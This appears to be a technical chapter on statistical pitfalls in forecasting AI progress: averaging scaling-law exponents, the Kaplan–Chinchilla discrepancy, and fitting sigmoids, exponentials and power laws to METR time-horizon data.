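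These corrections also assume that, without publication bias, a study's slope is unrelated to its standard error. Trend data can violate this assumption. A study of recent years covers a shorter period, so its slope has a larger standard error. If progress has sped up, that slope will also be steeper, which is the same pattern that publication bias produces.

### How merging the points can create a false slope

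A forecaster who fits one line to all the points, instead of a separate slope to each study, risks Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group changes or reverses in the combined data. In the example below, results rise by 0.2 a year in both studies. The older study covers years 0 to 2 and the newer one years 3 to 5.

| Newer study's test | Older study | Newer study | Slope within each study | Slope of merged points |
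|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| More lenient | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The merged slope is a weighted average of the slope within studies and the slope of a line fitted to the studies' means. Here the line through the means gets 77% of the weight, because dates vary more between studies than within them. Fitting a shared slope but giving each study its own starting level recovers 0.20 in both cases. The same effect explains why both halves of the training compute trend grew faster than the whole period.

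Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, gives a formula for this gap. Suppose each system i follows yᵢ = cᵢ + βxᵢ on logarithmic axes, with its own level cᵢ. A line fitted across systems at one time then estimates:

β + Cov(c, x)/Var(x)

The extra term is zero only if levels do not tend to rise or fall with system size. Across 381 US metropolitan areas, Kirkley found that income rose with population to the power 1.07. Within the same areas over 51 years, the exponent was 1.01 ± 0.04, which is consistent with income growing in proportion to population. The gap of about 0.06 is as large as the differences between competing theories of how cities grow. Data from a single year cannot reveal this gap, because a larger exponent with suitably adjusted levels fits them equally well.

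Comparing AI models carries the same risk if the developers with the largest models also have the best data and training methods. This is a good reason to prefer slopes estimated within studies that train models of several sizes with one recipe.

A forecaster can also check whether one exponent describes the data. Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, calculates the slope between every pair of cities, log(Y₂/Y₁)/log(P₂/P₁), where Y is the outcome and P the population. Pairs of similar size give widely varying slopes because noise dominates, but if a single power law holds, the slopes should converge as the size ratio grows. For weekly income in the UK, most pairs with a ratio above about 100 gave slopes of 1.0 ± 0.1. Barthelemy also cites work on UK data in which some exponents moved from below one to above one when researchers changed the definition of a city. An average of such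 exponents would depend on how many studies used each definition.

### Why a sum of power laws bends upward

Averaging exponents also fails when the forecaster wants a total. Suppose a quantity is the sum of several power laws with positive coefficients:

F(x) = Σaᵣx^αᵣ

On log-log axes, the slope of F at any point is the average of the exponents αᵣ, weighted by each term's share of the total at that point. As x grows, the terms with larger exponents take over and the slope rises. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves that the slope rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents:

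d(slope)/d(ln x) = Σwᵣ(αᵣ − slope)²

Here wᵣ is the share of term r. The right side is never negative, so the curve bends upward unless all the exponents are equal. A straight line fitted on log-log axes is therefore too low everywhere beyond the data.

For example, fitting a power law to F(x) = x^0.5 + 0.01x^1.5 at x = 1, 10 and 100 gives an exponent of 0.65.

| x | True value | Fitted power law | True value ÷ fitted value |
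|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 348 | 82 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 364 | 28 |

The simple average of the two exponents, 1.0, is the correct slope only at x = 100, where the terms are equal. The same problem arises with exponential growth. If the slopes of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 described three parts of one total, the total's growth would eventually approach 0.90 orders of magnitude a year, not the average of 0.62.

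Canale applies the result to the effort needed to correct different kinds of unsafe behavior as models grow. In a toy model with invented parameters, a fit to small models gives an exponent of 0.91, although the long-run exponent for the failures that developers detect is 1.15. The fit would therefore wrongly suggest that effort grows more slowly than model size, when in the long run it grows faster. Canale also measured the effort needed to correct risky stated dispositions in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The overall exponent was 0.48, but the slope between neighboring sizes approached 1 among the largest models. A mixture would produce this pattern, but data from one model family cannot rule out other causes.

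The proof requires positive terms with fixed exponents. If some terms level off or disappear in larger models, a fit to small models can overshoot instead.

The exponents can be negative or zero, so the result also covers Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, in which the constant E is a term with an exponent of zero. A single power law fitted to total loss therefore underestimates the loss of very large models.

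### Why two studies disagreed about the best model size

The best-known conflict between published exponents concerns how to spend a training budget. For a fixed amount of compute C, a developer can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Researchers describe the best number of parameters N with a power law:

N ∝ C^a

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated in 2020 that a, the exponent relating the best model size to compute, was about 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated about 0.50 in 2022 and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would be about 155 times as large under the first estimate, but about 32 times as large and trained on more data under the second. Developers acted on the higher value, which influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Chinchilla then outperformed larger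 models that had used a similar amount of compute.

A random-effects average of the two would be about 0.6, which neither study supports. Researchers learned more by finding out why the estimates differed. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, imitated the 2020 setup and then changed one thing at a time, using over 900 training runs in all. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text:

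| Cumulative change | Exponent a | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Setup similar to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.835 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.706 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Shorten the warmup for smaller models | 0.602 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.571 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.49–0.50 |

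The starting point is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted estimate was 0.88. They reached 0.73 by correcting for having used the same batch size (the amount of data per training step) for every model.

The main causes all affected small models more than large ones, which tilted the line. Leaving out the last layer understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models but 90% for the smallest. The warmup, a period at the start of training when updates gradually get larger, was so long that small models needed extra data to get past it. The fixed batch size left the best small models with only a few hundred training steps. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected the learning-rate decay, the gradual shrinking of updates later in training, but correcting it moved the exponent by only 0.03.

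The intervals in the table are at most 0.03 wide, but the setup changed the exponent by 0.34. A single study's standard error doesn't measure error due to the setup, so a fixed-effect average of such studies would look extremely precise and could still be far from the true value.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how the 2020 study counted parameters. It left out embeddings, the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. When Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left out the embeddings and used the 2020 study's range of model sizes, the fitted exponent was 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

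The two explanations overlap but differ in how much they attribute to counting. Porian and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice because their models had 5 million to 901 million parameters, while Pearce and Song's had under 5 million. Both teams found an exponent near 0.50 and concluded that learning-rate decay mattered little.

### What the replication of Chinchilla found

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and the one that fitted their full loss formula gave an exponent of 0.454, with an interval from 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points recovered from a published chart and got 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, which agrees with the other two methods. An interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer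 than 500.

One of the original authors traced the problem to a setting that made the fitting software stop too early. Stopping early shifted the estimates and made the interval about 50 times too narrow. In a fixed-effect average, the faulty estimate would receive about 2,500 times the weight of the corrected one, because each weight is the inverse of the squared standard error. A meta-analyst should therefore check implausibly small standard errors before using them.

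The refit also shows why averaging a formula's parameters one at a time is risky. In the loss formula, B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data, and a larger B can partly offset a larger β.

| | B | β | Extra loss at 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 411 | 0.285 | 0.30 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.366 | 0.20 |
| Average of each parameter | 1,248 | 0.325 | 0.33 |

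The averaged parameters predict a larger loss than either original fit. Averaging the logarithm of B instead would give 0.24. The safest approach is to calculate each study's prediction at the scale of interest and average the predictions.

Despite these errors, the practical conclusion held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, altered the parameter counts in four ways and found that the key results withstood sizable changes. The results were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors, such as leaving out embeddings, which make up a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's.

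### What scaling papers leave out

Porian and colleagues could find the causes because they reran the experiments. The survey by Li and colleagues shows that a meta-analyst usually cannot find them from the published papers alone.

| What the paper provides | Papers (out of 51) |
|---|---|
| A quantified scaling law | 45 |
| A description of the training setup | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables in the equation | 36 |
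| A description of the evaluation | 29 |
| A description of the curve fitting | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved models | 17 |

Fifteen papers did not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Changing the counting method moved the exponent by 0.13 in Porian and colleagues' first correction, and meta-regression cannot adjust for a choice that papers do not report. Most papers that gave the number of data points behind each fit used fewer than 50. For the 17 papers that released scores or models, refitting the data with one method is better than averaging the published exponents.

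Choices too small for most papers to report can also change the fitted exponent. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, had 127 graduate students follow the same written protocol, each on three of 18 datasets. They fitted curves of error against training set size for simple methods such as decision trees and linear regression. The random seed was fixed, yet the exponents that different students got for the same method and dataset had a standard deviation of about 14% of their mean. The students had handled details such as missing values differently.

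If language model studies vary as much, an exponent of 0.50 with a reported standard error of 0.02 has an actual error of about 0.075. Professional teams may be more consistent than students, but they make many more choices than this protocol allowed.

A meta-analysis that takes one exponent from each paper ignores the uncertainty in choosing between curves that fit the same data equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs. They looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method had found, then extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute predicted to reach a given loss was 14 to 146 times higher on the most pessimistic curve than on the most optimistic one. These are extremes, not 95% intervals, and part of the gap arises because the standard method had not found the best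 fit.

### Whether there is one true exponent

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists published estimates of the exponent *a* from 0.36, for a model that handles several media, to 0.78, for one kind of protein model. Excluding Kaplan and colleagues' value, the ten estimates for models of web text have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Treating them as independent and equally precise gives a 95% prediction interval of about 0.41 to 0.65 for a new study. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model could then be 17 to 89 times as large. Several of the ten estimates come from the same papers, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

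An average exponent also doesn't give the height of the line. Czech and colleagues found that a popular method, which fits a parabola to losses at each compute budget, can recover the right exponent from noise-free data and still put the line at the wrong height. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the recommended number of training tokens was about 60% higher with this method than with a direct fit of the loss formula. The team estimated that the error would cost 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million.

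*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that current language models share fixed exponents. In their theory, loss falls with the cube root of both model size and data, so the exponent *a* is exactly 0.5, and only the coefficients depend on the data and architecture. Formulas with these exponents fit the Chinchilla data and two other model families well. If the theory is right, a fixed-effect average is appropriate, and the spread in published exponents comes from methodological errors like those in the 2020 study.

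The good fits are weaker evidence than they look, since Mlodozeniec and Frei's results show that quite different parameters can fit the same runs. Liu and Gore also left out some models that were trained too little to follow the predicted pattern, and they say the theory needs more verification. By contrast, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) concludes that theory probably cannot explain all of the diversity in published estimates.

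Ding's data show that a shared exponent can be a useful approximation even when the true exponents differ. For five of the six methods, using one exponent for all datasets, while letting each dataset keep its own coefficients, lowered R² by at most 0.011 compared with using separate exponents. Separate exponents still did better on a stricter statistical criterion for every method. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) similarly fits insurance models with shared exponents but separate coefficients for each type of model, and presents the result as a description that does not replace the separate exponents.

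### How much slopes vary across benchmarks

All of these exponents describe loss or a similar error measure, and predicting benchmark scores from loss requires another curve. Slopes of benchmark scores vary even more. Hardy and colleagues analyzed over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers six benchmarks, and estimated how much scores rise with each tenfold increase in parameters. They let the slope vary by benchmark, architecture, contributor and type of training. The standard deviation of the slopes was about 94% of the average slope.

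If the slopes followed a normal distribution, about one in seven would be negative, meaning larger models would score worse. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 30% of the variance in slopes, more than any other source. The average is therefore a poor guide to how much a larger model will gain on a particular benchmark.

The results were much more stable when the team used individual answers to estimate a general ability common to all six benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the slope is the same everywhere, the slope for general ability scored 0.97, compared with 0.53 for raw scores. The two figures come from different models and are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a forecaster interested in overall capability should estimate this general ability and fit one slope to it instead of averaging slopes from separate benchmarks.

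### Choosing what to average

An average exponent is meaningful when the studies measure the same relationship in the same unit and the remaining differences are too small to change the decision. For web text, a mean of 0.53 is good evidence that developers should increase model size and data at roughly similar rates, but it is not precise enough to choose the size of a model with 1,000 times the compute.

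The right calculation also depends on what the forecaster wants to predict:

| Forecast | What to use |
|---|---|
| A new case similar to those studied | Random-effects mean with its prediction interval |
| A case that one of the studies measured | That study's slope, adjusted by partial pooling |
| A total over several cases | A separate curve for each case, added together |
| Loss at a particular scale | Each study's prediction at that scale, then averaged |
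| A case with a known difference, such as a new type of data | Meta-regression, or a new experiment if there are few studies |

When two careful studies disagree by many standard errors, as the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws did, the forecaster should look for the cause before averaging. If no one can find it, presenting a separate forecast from each study is more honest than averaging their results, because the average may not describe either one.

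## Choosing between a sigmoid, an exponential and a power law

A forecaster has to choose a type of curve even when every result comes from one careful study, and the unit of measurement partly determines the choice. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off even if the models keep improving. An S-shape in percentages is therefore not evidence of a ceiling on capability. The forecaster can fix the logistic curve's ceiling at 100%, or slightly lower if the answer key has errors.

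Loss and time horizon have no built-in upper limit. A time horizon can keep growing as long as there are longer tasks, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) notes that a future system could technically have an infinite time horizon. Whether such a trend will bend is an empirical question, and the early part of the curve provides very little evidence about it.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

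Dividing a logistic curve y with ceiling L by the exponential that matches its early part, L·e^(k(t − t₀)), gives:

logistic ÷ matching exponential = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − t₀))) = 1 − y/L

A logistic curve falls below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of its ceiling that it has reached. It is 10% below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% below at half.

In practice the gap is harder to see than that, because the forecaster does not know the matching exponential and has to fit one. On a log scale, the fitted line is slightly less steep than the matching exponential, which removes most of the gap. The table assumes a straight line fitted to the logarithms of seven noise-free measurements of a logistic, spaced one doubling time apart as measured in its early growth.

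| Fraction of ceiling reached by the last point | Gap below the matching exponential | Largest miss of the fitted exponential | Overshoot three doubling times later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3% | 1.7 times too high |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 2.3 times too high |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | 3.8 times too high |

METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, which is as large as the gap between the exponential and the sigmoid at half the ceiling. Much of that error is common to all the models, so the points probably scatter less around the trend than the intervals suggest. But even if the random scatter were only 20%, the bend at a fifth of the ceiling would add just 4% to the squared error from the scatter alone. The bend becomes clearer as horizons grow, but growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half takes about 3.2 times the early doubling time, or 11 months if that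 doubling time is 3.6 months.

The logistic is also a favorable case, because its early part at least depends on its ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write a general sigmoid as:

y′ = k·H(y)·y

Here y′ is the rate of change and H is a damping term that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling, L. For the logistic, H = 1 − y/L, and three perfect measurements are enough to calculate L. But H might instead stay at 1 until y reaches L/2 and then fall linearly. The curve would then be a pure exponential up to L/2, and every higher ceiling would fit the measurements from before that point equally well, even if there were infinitely many and all were perfect.

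A forecaster who fits a logistic anyway will still get an estimate of the ceiling, L. According to Sandberg and colleagues, early fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound if damping increases at least in proportion to y. If growth meets most of its resistance early, the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound. They also mention a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once growth has passed a third of the ceiling, but this is hard to use because it requires knowing the ceiling.

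### What the growth rate can rule out

Each curve makes a different prediction about the growth rate, y′/y, which is the slope on a semi-log chart.

| Curve | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | g | Constant |
| Power law in time, y = a·t^b | b/t | Lengthens in proportion to t |
| Logistic | k(1 − y/L) | Roughly twice its early value by half the ceiling |
| Hyperbola, y = a/(t₁ − t)^b | b/(t₁ − t) | Shrinks to zero at time t₁ |

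METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen from seven months to about 3.6 months. The doubling time of a power law in time or a logistic only lengthens, so neither can fit the whole record as a single smooth curve. Growth could still level off at a ceiling later, even after speeding up for years.

A power law or a logistic is hard to distinguish from an exponential when its growth rate has changed only slightly. How quickly a power law's growth rate falls depends on the date chosen as t = 0. If that date is ten years before the first measurement and the data span two years, the growth rate falls by only a sixth over those two years. When a logistic reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by a tenth, which would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 4.0. One reanalysis of METR's data, described below, estimates the doubling time at 4.3 months with a 95% interval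 of 3.7 to 5.1, so a change of that size would be difficult to detect.

The floor of a scaling law can also be hard to estimate. If loss is E + A/x^α, where x is compute and E is the floor, the slope on log-log axes is −α(1 − E/loss). When E is a tenth of the loss, the slope is a tenth shallower than it would be with no floor. Over a narrow range of compute, a high floor with a large exponent therefore looks much like a low floor with a small one. The two fits give different forecasts at higher compute, because only the low floor allows loss to keep falling far below its current level.

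### Tools for comparing curves

A curve with more parameters will fit existing data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so analysts use criteria that penalize complexity. The two most common are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2q − 2 ln ℒ

BIC = q·ln n − 2 ln ℒ

Here q is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and ℒ is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With 15 models and ordinary least squares, a third parameter has to cut the squared error by about 12% to lower the AIC and by about 17% to lower the BIC. AIC's penalty is too weak for samples this small, so statisticians often add a correction.

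Cross-validation scores each curve on how well it predicts data that were left out when fitting it. Leave-one-out validation leaves out each point in turn. The points left out should not have near-copies in the data used to fit the curve. When METR (2026) compared curves relating a model's success to task length, it left out whole families of similar tasks instead of single tasks. The best predictor was a logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model. Estimating a separate steepness for each model, as METR's published horizons do, added more noise than information.

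Leaving out single points mostly tests whether a curve can fill gaps, because an omitted point usually has neighbors on both sides. A forecaster needs to know whether the curve can extrapolate. Forward-in-time validation tests this by fitting each curve to data up to a cutoff date, scoring it on later data, then moving the cutoff forward and repeating.

Even this test cannot detect a ceiling that is still far above the current level. If the ceiling is 100 times that level, the logistic and its matching exponential have differed by no more than 1% so far, so no criterion can distinguish them.

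All of these comparisons also require the curves to predict the same data in the same unit. If one analyst fits y and another fits ln y, their likelihoods are not comparable until the second analyst subtracts Σ ln y from the log-likelihood. The unit also affects squared errors. GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes, so a 10% miss adds 188 to the sum of squared errors when errors are in minutes, while predicting four minutes for a model whose horizon is two adds only 4. On a logarithmic scale, the second miss counts about 50 times as much as the first. Fitting in minutes therefore produces a curve that follows the newest models closely but may be far off for the older ones.

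### The sigmoid fitted to METR's data

This happened in the best-known challenge to METR's trend, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a logistic to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by minimizing squared errors in the horizon itself. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

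Those numbers overstate the sigmoid's advantage. METR fitted its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon, but the comparison scored both curves on errors in minutes, which only the sigmoid was fitted to minimize. Refitting the exponential in minutes would necessarily lower its error. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two, and the comparison scored both on the data used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the comparison unfair.

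Their table shows how much the fitting criterion matters. They fitted a more elaborate exponential to AI models' successes and failures on tasks, and its mean squared error was 2,875, over eight times that of METR's simpler exponential. The errors differ mainly because the two curves were fitted to different targets.

In a rough reconstruction, the sigmoid greatly underestimates GPT-4's time horizon. METR put OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at 1 hour 32 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, released that July, at 1 hour 50 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The inflection date falls between these releases, so the curve was at about 1.7 hours then. A logistic is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which implies a ceiling of about 3.4 hours. With its steepness estimated from the o3 and GPT-5 results, the curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, while METR measured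 four minutes. When errors are measured in squared minutes, this twelvefold miss counts no more than a 3% miss on GPT-5.

### METR's argument against a logistic

Ge and colleagues wrote that METR had considered a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. The appendix they cite contains a different argument. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* states that, with no sign of the horizon leveling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". An exponential with two parameters already explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. With only 11 frontier models in the original data, METR expected a curve with more parameters to overfit.

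METR repeats this on its current results page and adds that small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. It also calls the logistic a poor fit, which is too strong. An exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential under the same criterion. METR's argument is a good reason not to believe any particular ceiling from such a fit, but it does not show that the ceiling is far away.

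### How the implied ceiling compares with later results

A ceiling of 3.4 hours is a prediction that later measurements can test.

| Models | METR's result published | 50% time horizon | Compared with 3.4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3.5 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4.7 times |
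| Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | About 12 times |

The first of these results came out seven weeks before the paper's date. It was weak evidence by itself, because METR's interval ran from under two hours to over 20. The result for Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the sigmoid. The lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours, and its horizon was still 7.2 hours when METR used only private tasks. The paper used results from the original version of the test and METR tested Opus 4.6 on version 1.1, but version 1.1 would have had to inflate horizons 3.5-fold to explain the difference.

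According to the news site The Decoder, METR gives no precise estimates above 16 hours, but the result for Mythos Preview still rules out a ceiling of 3.4 hours. The November figure comes from Faisal and relies on estimated human times, so the multiple of 12 is approximate.

The sigmoid's inflection date also does not fit the data. Horizons grew by about 12 minutes a month from o3 to GPT-5, which should have been close to the curve's fastest growth, but they grew by seven hours in the two and a half months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Progress did not stall at a higher success rate either. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found Opus 4.6 slightly above METR's trend line at 50% success and about on it at 80%.

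The failed ceiling does not refute the paper's main point. Ge and colleagues say that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their example shows that a curve can pass close to the recent points and still imply a completely different future. The old exponential also proved fragile, since horizons by November were about double what it implied. The conference version repeats the stated aim but has a much stronger title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract also says that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. Later measurements count against that claim.

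### Curves with several bends

The paper's second model is more interesting because it offers a reason for the trend. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, and b and r are sigmoids for the base model and for reasoning. For models without reasoning, the last bracket is 1. The fit put the inflection point for base models at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of growth just as base models began to slow down, so the time horizon kept rising steeply.

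The paper also proves a theorem about products of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially. Its growth rate then falls in steps as each technology matures, and after the last inflection point the product levels off. The reason is easy to see from logarithms. If f is the product of k sigmoids σ(x − iα), where x is time and α is the spacing, then:

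d(ln f)/dx = Σ(1 − σ(x − iα))

Each technology contributes about 1 to the growth rate before its inflection point and about 0 long after it. The sum of these contributions can only fall over time, so the theorem's curve always bends downward on a semi-log chart. But METR's trend has bent upward since 2024. The fitted model can bend upward to match it because of a feature the theorem doesn't describe: reasoning enters as 1 + γ₂·r, which stays close to 1 until reasoning starts to matter.

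The fitted model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, after which the model levels off. Extending the old seven-month trend, as Cotra did, gives roughly 11 hours for that month. If the base component had nearly leveled off by then and the reasoning component was halfway to its limit, the ceiling would be around 20 hours, about half a working week. This evidence is weaker than the evidence against the single sigmoid, because the ceiling is a rough estimate and the newest horizons are uncertain.

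Adding a third sigmoid for whatever drove progress in 2026 would make the model fit, but each extra sigmoid adds two or three parameters, and 15 data points cannot support many of them. The earlier sigmoids also give no information about when the next one will come. Ge and colleagues recognize this and conclude that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a judgment they leave to experts in the field.

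### Four curves with nearly equal scores

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses all the task results from version 1.1 of METR's data. It fits a single Bayesian model that estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each AI model, and assumes that ability follows one of four curves over time. Since ability is roughly the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

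In leave-one-out validation, the four scores were within about 6 points of one another, which the author considers too small a difference to choose a winner. Each score is the sum of the log probabilities given to the hidden results. The dates below are the average dates at which each curve reaches two thresholds at 50% success, one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. One month means a month of working hours. The author chose 125 years because some forecasters associate it with the full automation of coding.

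| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

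Switching from a straight line to a quadratic moves the later date by two years and seven months, which is more than the full width of the straight line's interval. The saturating curve usually gives no date. An interval from any one of these fits therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of curve.

The power law could represent growth either slower or faster than exponential, and its estimated exponent left little room for slower growth. By contrast, when the author tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, the estimated date barely moved from the one assumed beforehand.

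A METR researcher objected in the comments that the analysis left out models from before version 1.1, and expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full record best. The author then added the older models, and the scores were even closer, within about 3 points, although no smooth curve fit a visible kink in the trend well. Newer results could separate the curves better, since the analysis stops at GPT-5.2 and the curves diverge most in the years after it.

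### Epoch AI's forward-in-time comparison

Epoch AI dealt with the kink directly by comparing eight curves on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. It used forward-in-time validation and ranked the curves by their typical error over the next six months, a period it had picked in advance. It also repeated the work with four ways of selecting and spacing the data, to check that frequent releases were not being mistaken for fast progress.

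On the first three measures, where a pair of straight lines predicted best, the line for reasoning models started higher than the line for other models and was about two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML is unlike the tasks that developers have recently trained for, because it allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would have been hard to detect.

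Epoch AI tested how stable the rankings were by removing each observation in turn and counting how often a different curve ranked first. It added any curve that ranked first in at least 5% of cases to the set of best performers, and several accelerating curves met that threshold.

The comparison supports faster progress since 2024, but it provides no evidence about ceilings because none of the curves tested levels off. The slowest-growing one is a straight line, and the smooth curves can only bend upward. A slowdown could have appeared only as a shallower second line in a two-line fit.

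The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models had changed the trend, and it included a curve with exactly that break among the candidates. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to include it. Forward validation keeps later results out of the fitting procedure, but the people who choose the candidates may already know those results.

### Predicting loss first and scores second

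For benchmark scores, forecasters can combine a power law and a sigmoid. They train a series of small models and fit two curves:

loss = E + A/C^α

score = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(κ(loss − m)))

The first equation predicts loss from training compute C. The second turns loss into a score, where c is the score from guessing, m is the loss at the midpoint and κ is the steepness. The method takes advantage of two known facts, that loss improves smoothly even in models too small to answer any questions and that the score cannot exceed 100%.

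Errors in the first step carry over into the second. On a test with four answer options and a steepness of 10, a loss estimate that is off by 0.03 changes the predicted score by up to about 6 percentage points. Extrapolated losses can be off by much more than 0.03, as Mlodozeniec and Frei's diverging fits to published training runs showed in 2026.

The second step has a problem similar to the hidden ceiling. Small models score close to chance, where the sigmoid is nearly flat, so their results provide little information about where scores will start rising quickly. Both curves in this example have a floor of 25%, the assumed chance of guessing correctly.

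| Loss | Score if κ = 10 and m = 1.0 | Score if κ = 6 and m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 26.1% |
| 1.4 | 26.3% | 27.0% |
| 1.3 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 42.4% |

On a test with 1,000 questions, each of the first three scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. A developer with only models in that range could not tell the curves apart, yet the curves' predictions for the larger model differ by 20 points. This is a practical concern because of the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found.

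The method is much safer when some of the small models already score well above chance. If none do, the forecaster can fit the probability that each model assigns to the correct answer, which may improve before the score does. The forecaster still has to assume that the relationship between loss and score in the small models will hold for the large one. A change in the training data or in later fine-tuning can alter that relationship without changing the loss formula.

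### Mechanisms and priors

When several curves fit the data equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, so the choice depends on what the forecaster knows about the process. Past sigmoid forecasts often failed because forecasters took the ceiling from the fit instead of from knowledge of the process.

Sometimes a ceiling is known, as when the number of people who use a product cannot exceed the population. Knowing the growth rate also helps. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy measurements before its midpoint. Over 500 repeats, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Individual estimates varied much more than these averages suggest. The simulation also made estimation easier by assuming beforehand that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centered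 on the true value.

The early data may also come from a different process than the later data. The first people to adopt a technology are usually enthusiasts, and their rate of adoption may not predict everyone else's. Time horizons may have a similar problem if developers have made the fastest progress on tasks whose answers a program can check, and fewer of the longer tasks can be checked this way.

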